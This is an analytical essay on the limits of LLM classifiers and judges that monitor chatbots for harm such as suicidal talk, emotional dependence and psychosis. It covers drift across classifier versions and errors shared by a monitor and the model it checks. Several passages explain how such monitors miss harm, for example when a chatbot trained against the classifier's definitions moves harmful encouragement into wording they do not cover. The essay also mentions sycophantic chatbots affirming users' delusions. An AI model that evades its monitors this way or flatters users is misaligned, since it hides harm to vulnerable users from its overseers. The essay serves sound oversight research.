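*Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025) describes a set of classifiers that detect emotional content such as loneliness and affection, and OpenAI has published their prompts. The prompts include a rule that if a user wants help with a fictional story, the model should not consider the story itself. A classifier for suicidal talk needs a similar rule, or it will count novelists who want help writing a suicidal character. But the rule would also exclude a user who describes his own plans as a character's. The two users' messages may be identical, and then no definition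 can separate them. The difference is in the users' lives, and at best an earlier conversation gives some hint of it.

A calm user who later acts on suicidal thoughts is even harder to detect. *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (2026) compared LLM judges with clinicians on conversations between chatbots and simulated users. The judges agreed with the clinicians more when the simulated user was in imminent danger and disclosed a lot than when risk and disclosure were lower, although, according to the paper, such subgroup results should be interpreted cautiously. Chatbots can make the problem worse by not asking about risk. In half of its 90 ratings of whether the chatbot had confirmed the user's risk, GPT-4o recorded a high potential for harm because the chatbot had not established whether the user was suicidal or unsafe. If the chatbot doesn't ask and the user volunteers little,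 the transcript may contain nothing to classify, and finding such cases would require outside information, such as hospital records.

A classifier for user satisfaction, like the one Microsoft runs on Bing chats, might well record a success when a user thanks a chatbot for agreeing that her neighbours are poisoning her. One of OpenAI's emotional classifiers looks for trust in the chatbot's support, typically expressed in phrases like "You understand me". *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial of ChatGPT in which participants who trusted the chatbot more also ended up more emotionally dependent on it. The researchers measured trust only at the end, so dependence may have produced the trust. Either way, gratitude and trust are poor evidence that a user is better off.

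### Emotional use of ChatGPT: classifiers beside users' own reports

That trial was part of a joint project by OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab, probably the best public test of whether classifier signals match what users say about themselves. Phang and colleagues built 25 LLM classifiers. Five looked for broad themes in a conversation, such as loneliness or dependence, and twenty looked for specific cues, such as a user seeking support or the chatbot using a pet name. The specific classifiers ran only if a related broad one had flagged the conversation. OpenAI checked each classifier against a small set of internal examples, then made about 36 million classifications of more than 3 million conversations without anyone reading the conversations.

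OpenAI also surveyed 4,076 users. The researchers could compare survey answers with classifier results for about 400 of them, who were heavy users of ChatGPT's voice mode and chatted mostly in English. Those who considered ChatGPT a friend triggered the classifiers more often. This is encouraging, but users chose whether to answer the survey, and considering a chatbot a friend is not a harm.

The researchers asked 2,539 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days, and 981 finished the trial. They assigned participants at random to text, a neutral voice or a more emotionally engaging voice, and to personal, non-personal or open-ended topics. Questionnaires measured loneliness, time with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic (roughly, compulsive) use.

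The two kinds of evidence agreed in some comparisons and parted in others:

| Comparison in the trial | Classifiers | Participants' own reports |
|---|---|---|
| Heavier against lighter users | More emotional cues | Lonelier, less social, more dependent, more problematic use |
| Text against voice | More cues | At equal usage, lonelier, more dependent, more problematic use |
| Personal against open-ended topics | More cues | At equal usage, slightly lonelier but less dependent, less problematic use |
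| Engaging against neutral voice | More cues from the chatbot, no clear difference in users | With long daily use, worse results for the neutral voice |

Personal topics are the clearest case of mismatch. Participants were told to discuss things like their most treasured memory, so their chats were emotional. The classifiers found what their definitions describe, but emotional talk did not go with dependence in this comparison. Anyone who used the cues to decide which topics foster dependence would have picked the wrong ones.

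Data from ordinary use were misleading in another way. In 398,707 conversations from late 2024, most classifiers fired three to ten times as often in voice chats as in text. When Phang and colleagues assigned people to voice or text at random, the classifiers no longer fired more often for voice. They infer that people who want emotional contact tend to choose voice. A company that compared the rates for two features could therefore mistake a difference between their users for an effect of the features.

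Fang and colleagues also ran classifiers for good and bad conduct by the chatbot. The chatbot showed empathy in 47% of text messages, against 43% with the engaging voice and 29% with the neutral one. It ignored the user's boundaries in 3% of text messages and 14% of messages with the engaging voice. A company that scored these versions only against a policy on supportive behaviour would prefer text. It would not learn that people who used text reported more dependence than either voice group at the same level of use. These differences in dependence were small (regression coefficients of −0.07 and −0.11 for the two voices, on a scale from 1 to 5), and the advantages of voice faded with heavy use. Fang and colleagues suggest that the supportive language may itself encourage reliance, though this is a guess from an exploratory analysis.

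The choice of unit also affects the results. Among about 6,000 heavy users of voice mode, most rarely or never triggered most of the classifiers, while a few triggered them in more than half of their conversations. A platform-wide average would hide those few. In the trial, the researchers counted a conversation as positive if any message in it was positive, which inflates the count for long conversations. For example, if the false-positive rate were 1% per message, about 10% of ten-message conversations and 63% of hundred-message conversations would be counted by mistake.

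Phang and colleagues tested a correction. If a conversation has N classified messages and m of them are positive, they calculate the chance that a random sample of K messages would include at least one positive:

adjusted score = 1 − C(N − m, K) / C(N, K),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. With K = 10, one positive message out of a hundred counts as 0.1 of a conversation instead of a whole one. The correction lowered the scores of the heaviest users somewhat but left the overall pattern alone. It is sensible for pet names. For suicidal intent it would be a mistake, because a single real cry for help in a long chat would also count as a tenth.

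Self-reports are also imperfect, because people may misjudge their own dependence. Paid volunteers who chat for five minutes a day are also unlikely to resemble the users who worry clinicians. Participants who began the trial lonelier triggered the classifiers more, but those who began it more dependent showed no similar pattern. That could mean the classifiers are poor at detecting dependence, or just that hardly anyone was dependent (the average early score was 1.45 out of 5). The trial had no group without a chatbot, so it can't show whether ChatGPT made anyone lonelier.

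### Counting patients instead of transcripts

Clinicians instead start with people who are already ill. Zachary Bergson and colleagues at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee reviewed the records of 215,712 patients who had received mental health care between December 2022 and April 2026. According to Psychiatric News' *AI Psychosis More Common in Patients in Their First Episode* (2026), they classified 28 patients (0.013%) as having "AI psychosis", meaning psychosis linked to chatbot use.

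The study's preprint, *Characterizing artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis in a large academic medical setting*, reports that the researchers found these patients by first searching the records for words such as "ChatGPT" and "AI". They discarded irrelevant records and patients whose main diagnosis did not include psychosis. Three raters then read the notes of the remaining 73 patients. Of these, 28 had AI psychosis, 17 had used AI without apparent ill effect, and another 28 had delusions about AI but no documented use of a chatbot. Without the raters' reading, all 73 would have been counted, 2.6 times as many.

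Vanderbilt's 0.013% and OpenAI's 0.07% are not directly comparable. OpenAI's figure is a share of one week's users, and Vanderbilt's is a share of patients over more than three years. OpenAI counted possible signs of psychosis or mania whatever their cause, whereas the Vanderbilt raters looked for a diagnosed illness and a link to a chatbot. OpenAI could therefore count someone with decades-old schizophrenia who mentions hearing voices, even if the Vanderbilt raters would not. OpenAI could also miss a patient the Vanderbilt raters counted, if the patient's chats looked like harmless enthusiasm for physics.

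Patient records also include the patient's history, which transcripts seldom do. The raters judged that the chatbot had amplified existing symptoms in 64% of the cases and had rarely set off new ones. In 61% of the cases, the patient was in a first episode of psychosis. Dolan (2026), in *“AI psychosis” appears rare but real*, describes chatbots as "associated with" worsening symptoms. The evidence supports little more than an association, because nobody knows how these patients would have fared without a chatbot.

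Clinical counts also miss people who never seek treatment and patients whose chatbot use no clinician wrote down. PsyPost describes a similar search in Denmark, which checked more than ten million notes on nearly 54,000 psychiatric patients for "chatbot", "ChatGPT" and twenty common misspellings. Even a search that thorough finds only what staff thought worth recording. The Vanderbilt study is also limited to a single site and uses a rating scale that nobody has clinically validated. Of its 28 cases, 24 came after OpenAI released GPT-4o, a notably sycophantic model, in May 2024. If the cases had been spread evenly over the study period, about 16 would have come after the release. But far more people were using chatbots by then, and clinicians had probably learned to ask about them, so the excess is weak evidence against the model.

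John Torous, a psychiatrist in Boston, told the Harvard Gazette (2026) that he had expected a wave of such patients after reading the news reports, but it never came. His experience is consistent with OpenAI's rate, even though that rate works out to hundreds of thousands of users a week, because many of those users may have been ill already, may not have been ill at all, or may never have gone to a clinic. We would need both OpenAI's count and counts of patients at clinics to choose between these explanations.

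### Judges that are consistent but miss real changes

An LLM classifier may also measure something other than what its definition describes. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, tested this by making small edits to texts and checking whether LLM judges changed their verdicts on whether a scientific claim goes further than its evidence. Some edits changed how far the claim went, which should change the verdict, while others changed only the style, which should not.

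*Invariance* is the share of harmless edits that leave the verdict unchanged, and *sensitivity to change* is the share of meaningful edits that change it. (Sensitivity to change differs from the sensitivity in the Rogan–Gladen formula.) A judge that gives every text the same verdict has an invariance of 1 and a sensitivity to change of 0.

Chen and colleagues tested seven judges on texts from four fields. Human annotators decided which edits really changed the meaning. The models that wrote, checked and judged the edits came from three separate families, so that no family evaluated its own output. Because judges differ in how readily they change a verdict, the researchers asked for graded scores and set the cut-off themselves, so that every judge kept its verdict after at least 90% of harmless edits. Overall, the judges kept their verdicts after 94.5% of harmless edits (invariance) but changed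 them after only 31.9% of meaningful ones (sensitivity).

The judges were worst at detecting a firmer commitment to the same claim. They were less likely to react when "may improve" became "substantially and consistently improves" than when a claim about one river basin became a claim about all basins. The gap was 0.121, and all seven judges showed it in the same direction.

None of these texts was a conversation with a distressed user, and a judge may do better with suicidal talk than with hydrology. But much of the difference between low and high risk lies in how committed the person is. "I sometimes think about not being here" and "I've decided not to be here after Friday" are both about suicide, but the second states a decision. A classifier that treated them alike could pass every consistency test a company ran and still miss a shift from the first kind of statement to the second across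 thousands of users.

Agreement with human labels does not show that a classifier is detecting the harm itself. Chen and colleagues tried to reproduce five public sets of labels with simple models that saw only surface features of the text, and the models matched 55–67% of the labels. A classifier can therefore score fairly well on such a set for reasons that have little to do with the text's meaning.

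### Problems that had no category

A classifier can detect a problem and still leave it out of the count if no category fits. *Catching One in Five*, published in June 2026 by staff of the company Lumivate, examines an AI agent that takes food and drink orders for a coffee brand in Singapore. An LLM judge scored each test conversation on whether the agent understood the customer's intent, kept to the brand's voice and personalised its service. The judge could also add a free-text note about a suspected bug.

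People who read the transcripts confirmed 30 recurring problem patterns, 15 of which fit none of the judge's three categories. Eight of those 15 involved losing track of the order, such as getting the cart or a quantity wrong. Three concerned safeguards such as asking for confirmation before placing an order, two concerned recovery after something had gone wrong, and two concerned safety, including allergens. In one test, which the judge categorized under brand voice, the customer mentions a dairy allergy after putting dairy drinks in the cart, then tells the agent to go ahead.

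The automatic check that decides whether the agent can be released flagged none of the 100 conversations in one batch, but people who read the same conversations confirmed 23 distinct defects.

The judge did detect such problems. In a set of 220 conversations, it wrote notes on 125, and 114 of those notes described a problem with confirmation or the cart. It scored 113 of the 114 under brand voice, the loosest category available. None caused a failure at the gate, because the engineers had never connected the gate to the quality scores. The gate reacted only when the agent crashed, gave no response or broke a fixed rule. The zero therefore measured how often the software broke down, although a manager could easily have read it as a measure of quality.

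The study is small, and it is better evidence about poor pipeline design than about what LLM judges can detect. It covers one agent and one brand, and its generated conversations deliberately favour difficult orders. A single analyst established the 23 defects. The judge's notes may also be less accurate than they seem. Two people independently read 80 conversations without seeing the judge's output and found defects in 15 and 9 of them, or at most 16 (20%) in all. The judge wrote notes on 57% of the 220 conversations. The samples may differ, but many of the notes were probably false alarms. The human count is also only a rough standard, because the two readers disagreed about which conversations had defects.

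Chatbot companies should worry more about the missing categories than about the badly connected gate. OpenAI's classifiers for emotional use answer only "yes", "no" or "unsure", so a model that came across an unlisted harm would have nowhere to record it. A free-text field would take little effort to add, and clustering tools such as Clio could group the notes and suggest new categories. *Catching One in Five* expects new categories to improve the labelling of problems but to recover few of those that a judge can see only by comparing several turns of a conversation. The paper has not tested this.

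### When a proxy is good enough

One response to these problems is to stop claiming to measure harm. In *Measuring Risk, Not Harm*, Akpinar, Kim and colleagues (2026) at Microsoft argue that nobody can monitor psychological harm directly, because it may build up over many conversations and depends on the user's circumstances. They instead detect eight observable behaviours in a chatbot's replies that are risk factors for such harm, and add up the detections over time. Checking whether a reply contains one of these behaviours is much easier than checking whether it hurt someone. A small trained classifier screens the replies first, which cut the number of calls to an LLM judge by 97.1% on WildChat.

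This is a good defence of many company metrics. An engineer who wants to know whether a new version affirms fewer delusions doesn't need to know how many users became ill. But the count can guide improvement only if reducing the behaviour also reduces the harm, and showing that requires evidence from outside the transcripts. The trial by OpenAI and MIT offers mixed evidence. The group with more emotional cues was the more dependent one in the comparison of text with voice, but the less dependent one in the comparison of personal with open-ended topics.

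The link between behaviour and harm must also hold after the company's change. Suppose that 20,000 of a million conversations contain a risky behaviour, and that one in 100 of these harms the user, compared with one in 10,000 of the other conversations. The total is 200 + 98 = 298 harmed users. If a new version halves the behaviour and nothing else changes, the total falls to 100 + 99 = 199. The count of risky conversations falls by 50% and harm by 33%, so the proxy exaggerates the improvement but correctly shows that there was one.

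Now suppose the company trained the chatbot against the same definitions the classifier uses, and some harmful encouragement remained in wording they don't cover. If one in 4,000 of the apparently safe conversations now harms the user, the total is 100 + 248 = 348. Harm has risen by 17%, even though the risky behaviour measured by the classifier has halved and the classifier has made no errors.

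## Changes over time in the classifier, the users and the definitions

A company that reports a fall in harm is comparing rates from two dates, and the comparison is valid only if the rate measures the same thing on both. Very small changes in the classifier can make the comparison invalid. Suppose 0.07% of users truly belong to a category and the classifier catches 80% of them. With a specificity of 99.95%, the company would report a rate of 0.106%. If specificity then fell to 99.90%, the reported rate would rise to 0.156%, a 47% increase, even though the true rate had not changed. The classifier would wrongly flag one more person in every 2,000, which nobody would notice by glancing through its labels.

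### Four kinds of drift

*Drift* is a change over time in the classifier, the conversations or the definitions that alters what a reported rate means. It has four main sources, and each tends to leave a different mark on a chart of reported rates:

| What changes | How it looks in the chart |
|---|---|
| The classifying model, because the company replaces it or a provider updates it silently | A sudden step, often on a date with no other news |
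| The definition or the prompt | A sudden step on a date the company knows |
| The users or their topics | A slow slope, or a spike after a news story |
| The monitored model's style, so that old cues no longer mark the same behaviour | A step when a new chatbot version comes out |

Any of these steps can become a slope if the change is rolled out gradually. The last row is the hardest to interpret, because a real improvement in the chatbot would produce the same pattern on the same date.

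The overall rate of harm can change because the mix of users changes, even if the chatbot does not. ChatGPT grew from about 800 million weekly users in October 2025 to 1.2 billion users a year later. Suppose the rate among the original 800 million stayed at 0.07% and the 400 million newcomers had a rate of 0.04% (an invented figure). The overall rate would fall to 0.06%, although the number of people affected had risen from 560,000 to 720,000. A perfect classifier would measure this fall correctly, but it would be a mistake to attribute the fall to an improvement in the chatbot. Newcomers may also use other languages or slang, which would change the classifier's error rates.

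### Perspective gave the same sentences new scores

The best-documented case of silent updates comes from content moderation. Perspective, a free service from the Google subsidiary Jigsaw, has scored text for "toxicity" from 0 to 1 since 2017. It uses a specially trained classifier rather than a general LLM with a written definition, but researchers relied on it in much the same way.

*On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research* (Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues, 2023) compares the scores the Perspective API gave to the same set of about 100,000 web sentences before September 2020 and in February 2023. Each sentence is split into a prompt and a continuation. The number of prompts that counted as toxic fell from 21,744 to 11,676, a drop of 46% (the paper's summary says 49%). About 10,000 prompts went from toxic to non-toxic, and 232 went the other way.

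The updates also changed comparisons between AI systems. HELM, a public benchmark, ranked 37 language models from least to most toxic, based on how often Perspective rated their output as toxic. It had kept each model's original scores, so models added at different times had been scored by different versions of the classifier. When Pozzobon and colleagues rescored all the output, 13 models' scores changed and 24 models changed rank. One OpenAI model moved from 35th place to 23rd. The benchmark was about six months old, and the researchers found no announcement that explained the changes.

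Jigsaw had good reasons to retrain Perspective, since an early version rated "I am a gay man" as toxic. But a classifier's measurements from before and after retraining are not directly comparable, whether retraining made it better or worse.

In *Bye Bye Perspective API*, Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) reviewed 241 papers that used or studied the API. They criticise Jigsaw for retraining the model without a changelog or a way for researchers to stay on an old version. Jigsaw will close the API on 31 December 2026, according to its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*. Hartmann and colleagues have published the API's scores for 5.9 million pieces of text, but after the closure nobody will be able to score new text on the same scale.

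### How much LLM judges change between versions

Recent studies have measured the same problem in language models that score text. Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, had twelve models mark 977 Brazilian practice essays on an exam's 1,000-point scale. The panel included five pairs of older and newer models, and every model received the same prompt:

| Version change | Change in average score |
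|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 to 4.5 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 | −133 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.6 | −19 |
| Amazon Nova Lite to Nova 2 Lite | +125 |
| Llama 3.3 70B to Llama 4 Maverick | −71 |

If a school had switched from Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 to grade essays, its pupils' scores would have fallen sharply even if their writing had not changed. Checking the correlation with human scores, a common test, would not have revealed the problem, because the newer model's correlation was slightly higher (0.53 against 0.51). Correlation measures whether two raters put essays in a similar order, so it can stay high when one rater marks every essay lower. All twelve models ran on one Amazon platform, so changes in the software that serves them may have contributed to the shifts.

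*LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (Zhang and Yang, 2026) tested judges on machine-learning research proposals and found that newer versions were not always stricter, so companies can't assume the direction of the error. GPT-5.5 was stricter than GPT-5.4 by 0.73 standard deviations, and for a third of the proposals, one model gave a passing score and the other a failing one. Qwen 3.6 was more lenient than Qwen 3.5 by 0.33 standard deviations. Mistral Small 3.2 gave 93% of the proposals the same score but still wrote a sensible, specific comment on each, so anyone who checked only the comments would have missed the problem. The failure was specific to the task, since the same model could still tell good code reviews from bad ones.

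A newer judge is not necessarily more accurate. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) compared successive releases of the MiniMax model on datasets where people had chosen the better of two answers. Accuracy differed by at most 2.2 percentage points between consecutive releases, and none of the differences was statistically significant.

These studies mostly concern graded scores, while a harm classifier answers yes or no. But a yes-or-no answer also implies a cut-off, and for a rare harm the cut-off is far out in the tail of the scores, where a small shift causes a larger proportional change in the share flagged. If a classifier's underlying scores followed a bell curve and it flagged the top 0.1%, a shift of 0.33 standard deviations towards flagging would raise that to 0.29%. Real scores probably don't follow a bell curve this closely, so this only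 illustrates how a modest change in strictness could almost triple a reported rate.

*A large language model for clinical outcome adjudication from telephone follow-up interviews* (Shi, Wu and colleagues, 2025) tested GPT-4 on transcripts of calls to heart patients. GPT-4 had to record whether each patient had died, gone to hospital or taken medication. Its agreement with experts, sensitivity and specificity all differed significantly between runs of the same test in September 2023, January 2024 and April 2025.

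### A self-harm detector that failed outside its benchmark

An unchanged classifier can still fail when the text changes. *Challenges and Remedies of Domain-Specific Classifiers as LLM Guardrails* (Zhang and Ren, 2025) describes a self-harm detector trained on Reddit posts, with posts from a forum about suicide as positive examples and posts from a forum for teenagers as negative ones. The detector did very well on other posts from the same two forums. The researchers then tried it on 20,000 entries from an internal AI platform's logs, which contained users' prompts and models' replies. Five people had labelled every entry.

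| | Reddit test posts | Live logs | Live logs after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 96% | 36% | 93% |
| Precision | 98% | 30% | 82% |
| Accuracy | 97% | 99% | 99.9% |

Accuracy went up on the logs only because nearly all the entries were harmless. Zhang and Ren don't give the underlying counts, but their percentages fit 89 true cases and 106 flags, of which 32 were correct. On those counts, the detector missed 57 cases and raised 74 false alarms. A company that counted flags would have reported a rate of 0.53%, which looks close to the true rate of about 0.45% even though the detector missed almost two thirds of the cases.

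Retraining the detector on log entries that people had identified as false alarms largely fixed it. By the same arithmetic, it then raised 101 flags, of which 83 were correct. The reported rate would have barely moved, from 0.53% to 0.51%, while the number of correct flags more than doubled. A steady reported rate is therefore no evidence that a classifier is stable. Microsoft compares the overall distribution of labels when it changes models, and that check would also have missed this difference.

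These results are probably too favorable, for two reasons. The researchers kept only entries on which all five people agreed, which removed the hard cases, and the retrained detector had learned from the same platform's logs.

Zhang and Ren tested whether style alone could affect the classifier by having a language model paraphrase the Reddit test posts. Sensitivity fell from 96% to 70%, while precision stayed at about 97%. They argue that the meaning had not changed, since an automatic measure of similarity was high for more than 98% of the pairs. That claim is slightly too strong, because in one of their published examples the paraphrase drops the writer's statement that he feels alone and wants a girlfriend. Some of the missed posts may therefore have lost real evidence of distress. Still, the test is the most direct evidence here that machine wording can make a classifier miss familiar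 content. New versions of a chatbot regularly change its wording, sometimes by accident and sometimes because training favours phrases that the classifier misses.

### Medical models in new hospitals and later years

Hospitals have more experience with this than chatbot companies, and they can often find out afterwards who was really ill. In 2018 Epic, a maker of hospital record systems, released a model to warn of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Hundreds of American hospitals adopted it, but outside researchers later found that it performed poorly. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* cites earlier work in which it caught 33% of cases and 12% of its alerts were correct. In the studies cited by *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, its AUROC ranged from 0.47, slightly worse than chance, to 0.83.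 One possible reason is that the model used antibiotic orders as a warning sign, so it partly reflected what doctors already suspected.

The second version of Epic's sepsis model is better. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) followed 227,091 hospital visits in four health systems and found AUROCs from 0.82 to 0.92. Each system had tuned the model on its own past patients, but the score needed to catch 60% of cases was still 14 in Michigan and 37 at Emory in Georgia. Any single cut-off would have caught a different share of cases in each place. A chatbot company that uses one cut-off for every country and language could have the same problem, and its global rate would then change whenever the mix of countries did.

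Language models that read doctors' notes also lose some accuracy on new material. *An agentic AI system enhances clinical detection of immune-related adverse events* tested how well a set of LLM agents found side effects of cancer immunotherapy in 884 notes that arrived between May and July 2025. The system remained useful but did worse than on older notes, which the paper attributes to changes in the mix of patients and in how staff wrote their notes. The researchers knew about the decline only because people had reviewed the new notes.

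Some models still perform well on data collected years later. In *Machine Learning-Driven Prediction of Intensive Care Units Mortality and Length of Stay*, a model trained on Hong Kong patients from 2008 predicted deaths among those admitted in 2018 with an AUROC of 0.85, against 0.88 for a model trained on patients from 2017. By contrast, *Episode- and Hospital-Level Modeling of Pan-Resistant Healthcare-Associated Infections (2020–2024)* reports a fall from 0.92 to 0.59 in one year, though that test had only 60 cases and the model may have been overfitted to begin with.

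The Hong Kong result is more reassuring about ranking patients than about counting them. An AUROC can stay the same while all the scores rise, but a count depends on how many scores pass a fixed threshold. The signs of a failing heart also probably change more slowly than the way teenagers talk about suicide or the way chatbots answer them.

### What OpenAI's warning implies

In an October 2025 post, OpenAI called its measurements an important way to track its progress, but cautioned that future measurements "may not be directly comparable to past ones" because its tools change over time. The measurements can track progress only if OpenAI works out how much of each change in the results came from the tools.

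Suppose OpenAI's estimate of the share of weekly users with possible psychosis or mania fell from 0.07% to 0.05%. That would be a 29% drop, or about 160,000 fewer people out of 800 million. It could mean that fewer users were unwell, or that a new classifier wrongly flagged one fewer person in every 5,000. A reader could not tell which, so OpenAI would have no grounds to claim success.

The post lists refinements to the taxonomies, better methods and changes in users' behaviour as reasons its estimates may change. These correspond to three of the four kinds of drift. The post omits the fourth, changes in the chatbot's own style, even though it mainly announced that OpenAI had taught the chatbot to reply differently.

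The warning applies less to the reductions of 65–80%, which compare two versions of GPT-5, if OpenAI graded both versions' replies with the same tools. OpenAI doesn't say whether it did. The A/B tests it reported for GPT-5.1 have a better design. With random assignment and one classifier for both groups, differences in users, definitions and classifier versions can't explain the result, although a difference in style still can.

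### Freezing, re-scoring and running two versions at once

Companies have three common ways to keep a series of measurements comparable. They can freeze the classifier and its prompt, re-score a stored sample of old conversations with the new version, or run the old and new versions side by side on current traffic. This is what each can detect or prevent if nobody relabels any conversations:

| Kind of drift | Freezing | Re-scoring old samples | Running both |
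|---|---|---|---|
| New classifying model | Prevents it | Measures the jump on old conversations | Measures the jump on current ones |
| New definition or prompt | Prevents it | Measures the jump on old conversations | Measures the jump on current ones |
| New users or topics | Misses it | Misses it | May give a hint |
| New chatbot style | Misses it | Misses it | May give a hint |

Freezing a classifier works only while the old model is available. During Sunkavalli's study, the provider withdrew access to Claude Sonnet 4, and all twelve test requests meant to check that it was still behaving normally were then refused. A company can avoid this by using its own model or one with downloadable weights. But a frozen classifier also becomes more outdated over time. Zhang and Ren used the same version of their first detector on Reddit and on the live logs, and keeping it unchanged did not help.

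Re-scoring the same examples over time takes little work and shows clearly whether the classifier has changed. In *Who Drifted* (2026), Li mixes a fixed set of human-labelled examples into the stream of new ones that the language-model judge is scoring. Only a change in the judge can move the scores of the fixed examples. When Li replaced Gemini 3.1 Pro with Gemini 3.5 Flash without flagging the switch to the monitoring system, the system correctly identified the judge as the source of the change in all 60 runs. This was a switch to a different class of model, so a small update might be harder to detect. A simpler method, which repeats an ordinary significance test whenever a new score arrives, raised a false alarm in 75% of runs in which nothing had changed, because each repeated test adds another chance of a false alarm.

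The same design can miss a loss of accuracy in the judge. If the judge starts to misread a new chatbot's style, the scores of the old examples don't change, so Li's rule would attribute the resulting change in the chatbot's scores to the chatbot instead of the judge.

The sample also has to suit the harm. Sunkavalli found that re-scoring 20 essays was usually enough to detect four of the five version changes, and about 100 were enough for the smallest. Small samples work there because every essay gets a score, but a hundred harmless conversations would almost certainly produce no false alarms at a specificity of either 99.95% or 99.90%. In the example that opened this section, the company would need to re-score stored conversations from about 100,000 users. The old settings would flag about 106 of those users and the new ones about 156, so the jump would be obvious without anyone reading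 the conversations. But re-scoring wouldn't show which count was closer to the true number, 70.

A company that knows the size of the jump can convert its old figures by multiplying them by 156/106, or 1.47, but only while prevalence stays the same. If the true rate fell to zero, the old version would give 0.05% and the new one 0.10%, a ratio of 2. At a true rate of 0.7%, the ratio would be only 1.08. Zhang and Yang's more careful conversions reduced the disagreement between GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 only from 33% to 19%. For Google's Gemma, no single conversion could have worked, because the new version was stricter than the old one on weak proposals and more lenient on strong ones.

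Running the old and new classifiers together avoids relying on old conversations. The hospitals in Wong's study did this with the Epic models, using the new one for alerts while the old one ran silently. They could tell that the new model was better at all four sites only because medical records showed which patients had developed sepsis. A chatbot company that ran two classifiers without human labels would learn only how often they disagreed. If they disagreed more over time, users or the chatbot might have changed in a way that affected one classifier more than the other. A change that caused the same errors in both would not affect how often they disagreed.

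Even with all of these precautions, a change in a chatbot's style can distort the measured rate of harm. Suppose that 1% of a chatbot's replies to distressed users are harmful, both before and after an update that changes its style. The classifier raises no false alarms, but it catches 96% of the old version's harmful replies and only 70% of the new version's, the same drop that Zhang and Ren measured after paraphrasing. The reported rate falls from 0.96% to 0.70%, an apparent improvement of 27%. An A/B test shows the same improvement, and the frozen classifier gives stored samples the same labels as before. Someone would have to read replies from both versions, including those the classifier did not flag, to discover that the true rate had not changed.

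## Errors shared by the classifier and the model it monitors

The remaining assumption is that the classifier's errors do not depend on the monitored model's errors. Measuring the classifier's sensitivity may not be enough to account for missed cases, because sensitivity is an average over the harmful replies in a test set, and the classifier may be worst at recognising the replies in which the chatbot actually does harm.

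### What counts as correlated error

*Correlated error* means that the classifier misses harm done by the monitored model more often than its average miss rate suggests. Suppose a classifier misses 20% of the harmful replies in a test set written by clinicians. If it also misses 20% of the harmful replies that the chatbot gives to real users, the company can correct its count. If it misses 40% of those, the errors are correlated, and the same correction still leaves out a quarter of the harmful replies.

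Even a small correlation matters when harm is rare. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for how often two models make the same mistake. Applied to a chatbot and its classifier, it becomes

share of conversations with missed harm = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)),

where p₁ is the share of conversations in which the chatbot does harm, p₂ is the share in which the classifier would miss harm if it occurred, and ρ is the correlation between the two. With p₁ at 1%, p₂ at 20% and no correlation, the classifier misses a fifth of the harmful conversations. A correlation of 0.05 doubles that to two fifths. If only 0.1% of conversations are harmful, the same correlation makes the classifier miss 83% of them. (A correlation of 0.05 is larger than it looks, because at that rate of harm the highest possible value is about 0.06.)

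Correlated error differs from *self-preference*, a bias that makes a judge score its own outputs higher than equally good outputs from other models. A judge can have this bias and still notice every dangerous reply. It can also miss the same danger in any chatbot's replies without favoring its own. Correlated error also differs from plain inaccuracy, which affects all kinds of harmful replies equally and so leaves the percentage trend intact.

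### A fall in harm that looks larger than it is

Suppose a chatbot gives 1,000 harmful replies in a month. In 600 of them it goes along with a plainly dangerous plan, and the classifier catches 95% of these. In the other 400 it warmly agrees with users who are cutting themselves off from everyone they know. Neither the chatbot nor the classifier has learned to treat this as harmful, and the classifier catches only 20% of these replies. The classifier raises no false alarms.

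The company then retrains the chatbot on the kind of reply that dominates its flags. This removes 90% of the dangerous plans and leaves the other kind untouched:

| | Before retraining | After retraining | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous plans | 600 | 60 | −90% |
| Agreement with withdrawal | 400 | 400 | none |
| All harmful replies | 1,000 | 460 | −54% |
| Replies the classifier counts | 650 | 137 | −79% |
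| Sensitivity | 65% | 30% | |

The improvement is real, but the company overstates it. Dividing the new count by the old sensitivity doesn't help much, because 137 divided by 0.65 is 211, less than half the true number. An A/B test with the same classifier would show the same 79% fall. If the classifier had caught 65% of both kinds, it would have counted 650 replies and then 299, which gives the correct fall of 54%.

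More retraining makes the measurement worse. If the company removed the last 60 dangerous plans, the classifier would count 80 of 400 replies, and its sensitivity would fall to 20%. The written definition may cover all of these replies, but better wording alone would not solve the problem if the classifier cannot recognise what the words describe.

### Different models, same wrong answers

A chatbot and its classifier could make the same mistakes because they learned from similar data or come from the same developer. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) is the largest study of shared mistakes, covering more than 350 models. On HELM, where each multiple-choice question had three wrong options, two models that both got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected by chance. On a leaderboard run by Hugging Face,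 a company that hosts AI models, they did so 42% of the time, compared with 13% expected by chance.

Models from the same company agreed more often on wrong answers, but so did more accurate models, even from different companies. On HELM, sharing a company was associated with 2.2 percentage points more agreement, and an increase of one standard deviation in one model's accuracy with about 5.5 points more. Mistakes in the answer key may explain part of this, since two accurate models that give the same correct answer are both marked wrong when the key is wrong. Company names are also a poor guide to which models are alike. A Google model and a model from the company Writer chose the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between them.

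The same study used some models as judges, marking another model's answer correct if it matched the judge's own. Each judge overstated the accuracy of weaker models, often most for models from its own company, because it marked shared mistakes as correct. It understated the accuracy of stronger models because it marked their right answers as wrong on questions it had got wrong itself.

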